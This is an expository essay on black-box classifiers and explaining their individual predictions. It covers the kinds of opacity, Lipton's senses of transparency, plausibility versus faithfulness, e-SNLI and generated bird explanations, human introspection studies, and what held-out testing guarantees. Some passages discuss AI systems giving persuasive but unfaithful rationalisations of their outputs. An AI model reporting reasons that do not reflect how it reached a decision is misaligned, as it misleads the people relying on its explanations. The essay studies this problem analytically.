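# Black-box classifiers and the explanation of their individual predictions

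## What a black-box classifier is

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input may be an image, an email, a loan application or a set of laboratory results, and the classes may be the ten digits, spam and not spam, or high risk and low risk. In a black-box classifier, people can see the inputs and outputs but either cannot inspect the computation or cannot follow it. The term comes from engineering, where a black box is any system that people study from the outside. In practice, a bank may refuse someone a loan based on a classifier with a good record of accuracy, while nobody involved, sometimes including the people who built it, can tell the applicant why.

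### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most classifiers work in two stages. The function first computes a numerical score for each class, and a simple rule then turns the scores into a decision. With ten digits, the rule is usually to choose the class with the highest score. When there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and the rule compares it with a cut-off. For example, the bank might refuse an applicant whose estimated probability of default exceeds 0.2.

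Logistic regression, an old and simple method, shows the parts. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write its score as

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the input, w holds one weight for each of those numbers, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, multiply each input number by its weight and add up the results. The outer function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a probability. A rule then compares s(x) with a threshold. Lowering the threshold typically catches more of the true cases but also raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For that reason Bandeira and colleagues call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". A refused applicant can therefore ask both why her score was 0.23 and why the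 bank set the threshold at 0.2, and somebody at the bank ought to be able to answer the second question even if the score is hard to explain.

Developers fit the weights to examples instead of writing them by hand. They collect examples whose class is already recorded, such as images of digits with the right digit attached, or old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The recorded class is the example's label. The developers then choose a family of functions and search it for the one that best fits the labelled examples. To compare functions they need a loss, a number that measures how bad each answer is. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) gives the simplest version: 0 when the function's answer matches the label and 1 when it does not, added up over all the training examples. Minimising that count directly is in general computationally infeasible, so developers use a smoother loss, under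 which a score of 0.99 for the wrong class adds more to the total than a score of 0.6, and reduce it in small steps. In logistic regression, each step changes a weight in proportion to the average, over the examples, of the error (score minus label) times the input number that the weight multiplies. Many developers add a penalty on large weights to keep the function from merely fitting chance features of the training examples. The procedure uses each example's label but no reason why the example has that label.

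Since a function can fit its training examples perfectly and do badly on everything else, developers set part of the labelled data aside before training, often a fifth of it. This is the held-out test set. The error on it is an average of the losses:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the classifier, ℓ the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ the input and label of each of the n test examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions that justify treating this average as an estimate of the error to expect on new cases. The developers must not have used the test data in training. The test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the same one that supplies the new cases (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). And there must be enough of them. How many is enough is a matter of arithmetic: with 1,000 test examples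 a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the measured error rate within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability, and with 10,000 examples within about 1.4. The i.i.d. assumption is harder to secure. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) puts it in everyday terms, as a demand that future data come about in the same way as the test set, and in use they often do not.

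When the conditions hold, a classifier can be very accurate. On MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about one mistake in 770 images. But this figure summarizes performance over the whole collection and doesn't explain why a classifier mistook a particular 4 for a 9.

### Why people cannot see in

People call a classifier a black box for different reasons. Many writers divide these reasons as Jenna Burrell did in a 2016 paper. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, calls the three categories intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

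In the simplest case, the owner keeps the model secret. Owners usually justify this by claiming that the model is a trade secret, or that people who knew how it worked would game it by changing their behaviour to get a result they do not merit. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn courts and regulators against taking either claim at face value. Trade secret law, they argue, rests on the assumption that competitors can eventually buy a product, take it apart and work out how to make it, which ends the secret. A scoring system gives competitors no such product to examine. Its results are spread across many applicants, and often only the owner can tell whether they were right.

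Illiteracy makes a model opaque to some observers but not others. A defendant who receives the source code of a risk score may not understand it, while a statistician on the defence team would. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for a person to go through. Here illiteracy overlaps with cognitive mismatch, in which the computation is too large, and its parts too unlike human concepts, for anyone to follow.

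Each of these needs its own remedy. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), forced disclosure restores oversight of a sentencing tool whose owner claims trade secrecy. Disclosure does much less about cognitive mismatch, even in a small model. Bandeira and colleagues had their students train a small neural network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes 784 input numbers. A hundred intermediate units each compute a weighted sum of all 784 and pass on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A final unit computes a weighted sum of those hundred results and squeezes it into a score. Counting the weights and the constant added to each sum, the network has 78,601 adjustable numbers.

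Suppose the owner publishes every parameter. A reader could then check the score for a single image by hand, which would take about 218 hours at ten seconds per multiplication. The reader would then know that the arithmetic was correct, but would probably still have no idea what the thirty-seventh unit responds to, or why a slightly crooked 4 had a high score for 9. The mismatch remains even when nothing is secret. Current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) accordingly describes their opacity as intrinsic to the mathematics and not merely a product of secrecy. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which concerns what victims of AI systems must prove in court, notes that even a system's creators, with access to its code, parameters and data, find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision.

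Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate this kind of opacity. They observe that somebody chose the opaque method and could often have chosen a more readable one that performed only slightly worse. They add that an owner can disclose the objective and training data of any model. This is a fair point about holding an institution to account, but it helps the refused applicant less, since she cannot learn from a description of the training data why her own score was 0.23.

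### What transparency would require

Transparency, like opacity, has several forms. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent".

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. This definition is ambiguous because a large model may need only a short calculation for each prediction. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on the way to each answer can have 1,024 end points. A person can follow one case through it in a minute but cannot hold the entire tree in mind. Lipton concluded that no family of models is transparent by nature. A deep enough tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to understand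 than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In another of the textbook's exercises, students fit a logistic regression to 30 measurements of breast tumours and use the weights to identify which measurement best predicts malignancy. Lipton advises caution with such readings. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Even if every part of the model is clearly named, a reader who took that weight for the effect of the vaccine could get its direction wrong.

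Algorithmic transparency, finally, is about the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, for example, has exactly one best setting of its weights. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a related distinction that Anders Søgaard drew in 2023, between not knowing why a network gives a particular output for a particular input and not knowing why training left its parameters at the values they have.

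A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. When logistic regression classifies a digit from its 784 pixels, the training is transparent and a person could do the calculation for one image by hand in a long afternoon, but the weight on a pixel near the middle means very little. Humans pass none of the three tests, as Lipton remarks, yet they explain their decisions to one another all the time. So a decision must be explainable in some other sense.

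### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the whole classifier. In the decision tree, the ten answers that led to one applicant's refusal are a local explanation, and she can read them without looking at the other 1,023 end points. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure after training. It might be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of a scan, or a set of past cases that the model treats as similar. The two terms are independent. The path through the tree is local but needs no extra procedure, and a post-hoc summary of an entire network is global. The post-hoc approach is attractive because developers can keep an opaque model, with whatever accuracy it has, and add the explanation later.

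An explanation added to a prediction may have little to do with the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, which for a classifier means how it behaves and what the output depended on. If developers train a second program on explanations written by people and use it to attach a paragraph to each prediction, the paragraphs will read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe the classifier's computation. A judge who believes such a paragraph about a forecast of reoffending may be worse off than a judge given no explanation.

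Whether an explanation helps people does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation makes them suspicious, but none of the highlights show what mattered to the system. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation either, because anyone who could recognise the true account would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

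They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and it makes sense to ask how much and on which ones. An explanation might be faithful enough for one decision even if the method that produced it is unreliable elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness outside classifiers, to verbal descriptions of a language model's internal states. For example, a description of the model as deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

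How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Lipton attributes the demand for explanations to a gap between a model's test score and what people care about when they use it. Some people want to find errors. A model that forecasts crime may be accurate and still reproduce racial biases in its data, which accuracy alone will not reveal. Professionals may need to decide whether to rely on an output. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to send a paper and is told only the name of a conference. The advice may be excellent, but she cannot combine it with what she knows. People affected by a decision may want to contest it. Lipton suggests that this requires an explanation whose claims could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. Scientists may want to learn about the world by treating a model's associations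 as hypotheses to test, since an association need not be causal.

A doctor may benefit from seeing similar past cases even if they don't explain how the classifier computed its prediction. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know what her score depended on, because disproving a claim that didn't affect the score won't change it.

People hold four main views about how to handle black-box classifiers. Some think thorough testing is enough. Others would keep the black box and explain each prediction afterwards. A stricter view is that consequential decisions require models that people can read. A newer view is that the system should write out its reasoning in words before it gives a decision.

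## Why such a classifier cannot put its reasons into words

The applicant whom the bank refused cannot learn why by asking the classifier. The model's size is part of the reason, but even a small classifier with published weights has three other limits. It outputs only a label, its training examples contained no explanations to learn from, and no part of its computation records how it reached the label.

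### What a label can hold

Picking one of K equally likely options takes log₂ K bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If some options are likelier than others, the average is lower. A digit classifier, which has ten options, therefore conveys at most about 3.3 bits per image, and a loan classifier that only accepts or refuses conveys at most one bit per applicant. If it refuses one applicant in twenty, the average is about 0.29 bits. If the bank's staff recognise eight equally common grounds for refusal, naming the right one would take three more bits, which an output of only "accept" or "refuse" cannot convey.

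Unlike a label, a score shows how close a case was to the threshold, but it doesn't show which features put it there. In logistic regression the score depends only on the total w·x + b, so every loan applicant whose total is −1.21 gets a score of 0.23. One of them may have a good income and several missed payments, and another a spotless record and hardly any income. A full set of scores, one per class, also shows which class came second. This is useful when a 4 was nearly classified as a 9, but it doesn't show what in the image made the two hard to separate.

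In theory, a number with enough decimal places could encode a sentence. But the developers would have to train the function to encode sentences this way, and ordinary training data contain no examples of this.

### Verdicts without reasons

When a moderator marks a post "unsafe", the label doesn't record why. During training, moving the classifier's scores towards the labels lowers the loss, whatever feature moves them. Two classifiers that give the same scores on the training examples therefore have the same loss, even if one depends on what a post means and the other on a turn of phrase. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) cite a classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

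OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company has traditionally built classifiers that flag harmful text. Staff label thousands of examples according to a written policy that defines what is unsafe, then train the classifier on the labelled examples. The classifier is never given the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

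A gaming forum might ban advice on cheating but allow complaints about cheaters. The moderators who label a post know which clause they are applying, but the training set records only the post and the label "unsafe". A classifier trained on this data cannot cite a clause, even if it agrees with the moderators every time. It may have learned the policy, or it may rely on the names of a few cheating tools that appeared often in banned posts. Developers accept this because such classifiers are fast, cheap to run and often accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that takes the policy as input and reasons before it classifies.

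Better labels would not be enough, because the classifier also has no access to its own workings. In the small network that separates 4s from 9s, no unit takes the weights as input, and none outputs a description of what the others did. A programmer could write a few lines of code to list how much each unit contributed to the final sum, but that would be a separate program, and its output would be something like "unit 37: +0.8". To turn this into a reason, somebody would have to know what unit 37 responds to.

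### Attaching a text generator

An obvious remedy is to add a second model that writes. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues did this for photographs of birds. Their classifier assigned each photograph to one of 200 North American species and was right 84% of the time. A text generator then used the predicted species and the classifier's internal description of the image, a list of 8,192 numbers, to produce a sentence one word at a time.

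The generator was trained on part of a collection of 11,788 photographs, each with five descriptive sentences written by people. The rest were kept for tuning and testing. The generator was trained to predict the next word of the human description, and was also rewarded for sentences that identified the species. The reward was the probability that a separate text classifier assigned to the correct species, given only the generated sentence. A sentence about a white bird with grey wings received a low reward because it fits many species.

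The results read well. The sentence justifying "Kentucky warbler", for instance, described a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five generators for 91 images, and this generator had the best average rank, 2.78. A generator that was given only the species name, and so produced the same sentence for every bird of a species, was close behind at 2.92. Experts can evidently like an explanation that doesn't depend on the photograph, let alone on what the classifier did with it. When Hendricks and colleagues gave their generator the wrong species, entering "painted bunting" for a picture of a cliff swallow, the sentence mentioned colours the bird did not have.

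*Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) distinguishes "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe evidence compatible with the output, and aims to produce the second kind. It also stresses that the people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining a classification. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a critic, a model that checks whether each attribute in the sentence is relevant to the image. This should catch invented colours, but the critic compares the sentence with the photograph, so it can accept a mention of a bird's red eye even if the eye played no part in the classifier's decision.

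Sentences that people wrote as reasons might serve better. Camburu and colleagues collected these for SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote down why the label was right. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by noting that holding a stick requires using one's hands.

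A model trained on this material first predicted a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Adding explanations barely changed its accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without them). Among the first 100 test pairs, the model labelled 80 correctly, but its explanations for those 80 scored only about 35% for correctness. Some of this is poor writing, since the researchers had picked the version that predicted labels best, not the one that wrote best. Still, the model can hardly be getting its labels from the reasons it gives, since those reasons are usually wrong even when the labels are right.

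Camburu and colleagues then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to about 64%, and label accuracy fell to 81.7%. In this design the label does depend on the explanation, but how the first network produced the explanation is as unclear as before.

An experiment on SNLI also provides a good argument for training on reasons. Certain words in SNLI's hypotheses predict the label; "sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but produced fewer than seven correct explanations. Such words therefore help much less with explanations than with labels, so a model that often explains correctly is probably using the content of both sentences somewhere in its computation.

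A generator trained on human-written reasons learns what a person would say to defend a label, which may not be how the classifier reached it. Suppose a classifier answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping". An accurate explanation would mention that word and its frequency in the training data. No crowd worker would write this, because it isn't a reason why two sentences contradict each other. Training would therefore count the accurate explanation as an error and push the generator towards saying that nobody can sleep while riding a bicycle. The target sentence is the same whichever classifier the generator is attached to.

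### Explanations that contradict each other

If a model's explanations came from a settled view of the world, they should at least agree with one another. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for inconsistent explanations from the e-SNLI model that explains first and then predicts.

The researchers worked backwards from the explanation. They took a sentence the model had written and turned it into its opposite, either by deleting a "not" or by recasting it in a form typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to go from explanations back to hypotheses, generated a new hypothesis that might lead the model to write the opposite sentence. The researchers gave the original model this hypothesis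 with the same premise and checked whether it produced the contradictory explanation word for word.

The model often contradicted itself. For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, it explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, 540 of them distinct. A hand check of 100 suggested that 82% involved realistic hypotheses, which leaves about 443 distinct pairs, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. Ordinary use should not be expected to produce contradictions at this rate, because the search deliberately looked for them. Three attempts to find contradictions by reading through examples found none. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) ran an improved search on three other explanation-writing systems, NILE, CAGE and WT5, and found contradictions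 in all of them.

A contradiction between two explanations shows a fault in the decisions or in the descriptions of them, but it does not prove that either explanation was unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about a picture. It might detect a dog when asked whether there is an animal, and miss the same dog when asked whether there is a husky. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately describe a faulty process. The model they tested derived its label from the explanation, so the false sentence about snowboarding helped produce a wrong label. A person who reads one explanation at a time has no way to notice such faults.

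### Language models as classifiers

Language models seem to remove the difficulty, because a single model can both classify and write. Such a model uses the text so far to compute a score for every possible next word or piece of a word, uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers can turn a language model into a classifier in three ways, depending on where they put the label.

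In the label-only setup, the developer gives the model a post and has it answer "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes scores for the two words, outputs one, and stops. The same model could write a competent essay on content moderation, but it does not use that ability here. It produces the label only by arithmetic on billions of weights, and the label carries at most one bit of information. To anyone who wants to know why the forum removed a post, the model is a black box in the same sense as the network for handwritten digits.

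A developer can also have the model write the label first and then an explanation. The explanation cannot influence the label in this order, but it can depend on the label, as the bird sentences depended on the species name. An advantage over a separate generator is that the same weights produce both, and the explanation can draw on intermediate results from the computation of the label, so it could in principle include some of the real reasons. But ordinary training does not compare the explanation with those results. It rewards text that resembles what people write or that people approve of, and after a verdict people mostly write a defence of it.

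In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) describes a similar combination in language models that account for human choices: "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator". Wang requires evidence for an explanation to rule out a system that merely writes reasons for a known outcome. One test is to swap the outcome and see whether the system gives equally good reasons for the opposite choice.

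When a language model writes its reasoning before the label, it computes the label from text that includes that reasoning, so the reasoning can change the label. The e-SNLI design made the label depend on the explanation by withholding the original sentences from the network that chose the label. A language model still has the post among its inputs, so it may get the label from the post regardless of the reasoning it wrote. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

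### People misreport their reasons too

People may be no better at explaining their own judgments. The best-known study in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

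Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation apply a general theory about what sort of thing causes what sort of response, and report whatever cause seems plausible, without looking inward at all. In another of their studies, which fits this idea closely, students read a passage from a novel either with or without a description of a baby's dirty crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the passage, yet 86% of those who read it thought it had made the passage more moving. Students who read the version without it predicted that it would have nearly the same influence. If people who never had an experience give the same account of it as people who did, the account probably doesn't come from the experience. A generator trained on other people's reasons is in much the same position, because it can learn to give plausible reasons without access to what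 caused the prediction.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as the ones for real choices.

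Later work suggests that people know more about their own choices than earlier studies implied. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many participants detect the swap and that some of them do not report it. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose between options that differed in several respects, such as rental homes, and then describe how they had chosen. They compared these descriptions with a computational model of each person's choices. Accuracy varied a good deal, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes what the stocking study tested, arguing that knowing how one decided is different from knowing what caused one to decide that way. Nisbett and Wilson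 themselves said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that reports are often right when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use this sort of evidence to argue that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. People who decide on loans and parole, they argue, rely heavily on hunches they cannot put into words. We accept a judge's reasons when they are stated as beliefs and aims, without asking how the judge's brain produced the decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this explanation from the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent and asking what it believes and wants. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they think the explanation should be of this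 everyday kind and need not describe the algorithm's inner workings.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that everyday explanations, such as those in terms of beliefs, are sometimes the wrong kind. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An investigator needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying that the stabilising software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves this out.

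They have another reply, which bears more directly on classifiers. Suppose an image classifier's decision depends on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · x₂⁻³ · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No belief about dogs or cats corresponds to this quantity. Someone can always write a sentence that sounds like such a belief, but it may not describe anything in the computation. Zerilli and colleagues ask only for the kind of reasons that people give, but such a classifier may be unable to give even those. I think this is the stronger reply, although it applies only where the features cannot be put into words, which has to be shown case by case.

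Günther and Kasirzadeh also point out that engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, and that people bear more responsibility for what they design. The bank can rerun the refused applicant's file through its classifier with one entry changed, but a loan officer who judges the same file twice will remember the first time.

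## The view that thorough testing is enough

Some people think it is reasonable to rely on a black-box classifier without explaining its predictions, provided it has been right on enough cases of the kind it will be used on. Testing this doesn't require looking inside the classifier. People who hold this view would ask the bank to show that its scores are accurate for applicants in general and for applicants like the one it refused, but they would not ask how her file led to a score of 0.23.

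### Treatments that nobody could explain

The best-developed defences of this view concern medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on things they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. A structural engineer can justify a bridge from a nearly complete theory of loads and materials, but medicine seldom has such a good theory. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses often goes beyond what trials have tested and relies on mental associations that nobody else can inspect.

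London also thinks that convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. A theory of how drugs act led doctors to give high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants to women with end-stage breast cancer, but the treatment did not help. London argues that patients are harmed if a simpler, less accurate model misses more disease, and he calls a blanket preference for simple models "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) that a preference for accurate black boxes may be the lethal prejudice, because the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with the output.

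The comparison with drugs supports randomised trials better than it supports held-out tests. A drug trial compares outcomes for patients who receive the drug with outcomes for similar patients who don't, while a held-out test only measures how often a classifier agrees with recorded labels. London asks for much more than a held-out test. He wants regulators to limit each classifier to the tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several data sets, look for circumstances that make it inaccurate, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it after deployment.

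London applies the same idea to a case that critics of black boxes often cite. A neural network trained on pneumonia patients ranked those with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care. It would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needs care, which the data could not show. Stating the intended decision in advance and testing for that decision would reveal the mismatch, but whoever designs the test has to know enough about how hospitals treat asthma.

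Other writers reach the same position because they doubt explanations. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that, for decisions about individual patients, existing explanation methods are unlikely to earn health workers' trust, reveal how the decision was made or reduce bias. It recommends rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach those goals. Internal validation uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data, and external validation uses cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

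External validation can show that a model is worse than its reputation, without any explanation of how the model works. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites a model for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using. Outside evaluators found that it gave a patient who had sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

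### Reliability as a reason to believe

People also want explanations for purposes other than accuracy, such as finding out whether a decision was justified or whether it discriminated against them. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, accepts these aims but argues that interpretability is only one way to achieve them. In her view, treating the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself hides the other solutions. A bank worried about discrimination, for example, could compare its classifier's error rates for different groups of applicants.

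Krishnan also doubts that an account of the computation would justify anything. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". That description could be accurate and still give no reason to think the answer was right. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, and some aims do seem to require an account of the individual decision. If the refused applicant suspects that the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, she needs to know whether that entry affected her score, and error rates for groups don't show this.

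In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support the view with reliabilism, the position in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For instance, people can know what is in front of them by looking, without understanding how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that hospital staff are justified in believing its results if its algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time.

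Four kinds of evidence can show that an algorithm is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether a result depends on some simplification in the model. They can also consider the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the judgment of experts. Durán and Jongsma think expert judgment matters most in medicine.

Durán and Jongsma argue that relying on transparency instead moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap or decision tree meant to show how the first one classified a mole. A doctor then needs some reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly, and if the second is opaque as well, she is no better off. This argument is stronger against a complicated explanation tool than against one whose output she can check. Durán and Jongsma also argue that reliabilism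 can do without transparency, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

They are clearer about the difference between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the warning and put safety first, so more evidence of the algorithm's reliability would not settle their disagreement. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

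Computational reliabilism also does not specify how much reliability is enough. Its formal definition requires only that the next results be more likely to be trustworthy than if the earlier ones had been right by luck. This does not give a hospital the numbers it needs to decide whether a dose calculator is safe.

### What a test result guarantees

The usual starting point is Hoeffding's inequality. If R̂ is the error rate measured on n test cases and R is the true error rate, then for any margin t

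P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin for 95% confidence, t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 test cases, this is the earlier figure of about 1.4 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 95% then gives a range of about 93.6% to 96.4% for the true accuracy, and ranges calculated this way miss the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

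The formula doesn't depend on the classifier's size or how it computes its scores. The margin is the same for a logistic regression with 30 weights and a language model with hundreds of billions, which is why defenders of testing can evaluate a classifier without examining how it works.

The bound requires the i.i.d. assumption and a classifier that the developers fixed before they looked at the test cases. Each loss must also lie between 0 and 1, and the labels must be correct, since R̂ measures only disagreement with the labels.

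The effects of some departures from these conditions are easy to calculate. If 10,000 scans come from only 500 patients, with 20 nearly identical scans each, the test provides little more information than 500 independent cases would, and the margin grows to about 6.1 points. If the developers compare 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, the margin has to hold for all of them at once, but it grows only to 2.3 points if they chose the candidates before seeing any test results. The effect of a change in the population after the test can't be calculated this way, because the test cases contain no information about how large the change will be.

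When a classifier makes no errors on a test, a different calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases this falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 2.2% here, because it has to cover classifiers that err much more often. Both bounds need the same assumptions about sampling and labels. An error rate of up to 0.1% could still mean 1,000 mistakes in a million cases, and the bound doesn't show who would be affected.

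Accuracy is harder to estimate for small groups. If only 100 of the test cases come from applicants over 70, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points either way for that group. This assumes that the 100 are independent draws from the group and that the developers defined the group before looking at its results. The margin is wider than necessary when accuracy is high. An exact calculation for 95 correct answers out of 100 gives a range of 88.7% to 98.4%, which is narrower but still too wide to distinguish a good classifier from a rather poor one.

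Krishnan proposes that people test for discrimination directly. Such testing can work, but it often requires more cases than anyone has yet collected. Suppose a bank's classifier is right 95% of the time for one group and 85% for another, and the bank has 100 test cases from each. A standard test would miss the gap about a third of the time. To know the classifier's accuracy for a group within 1.4 percentage points, by Hoeffding's inequality, the bank needs 10,000 cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, the bank needs either a million randomly chosen cases or a deliberate effort to collect more from the group.

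### What testing can offer about one case

An accuracy figure is the same for every applicant, but testing can also support a statement of how uncertain the classifier's answer is in a particular case.

The simplest such statement is a calibrated probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.23, about 23% belong to the class. To check this, developers group held-out cases by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that belongs to the class. If applicants scored around 0.2 default 30% of the time, the developers can fit a correction that maps 0.2 to 0.3 and check it on further cases. The sampling assumptions are the same as before, and each group needs enough cases.

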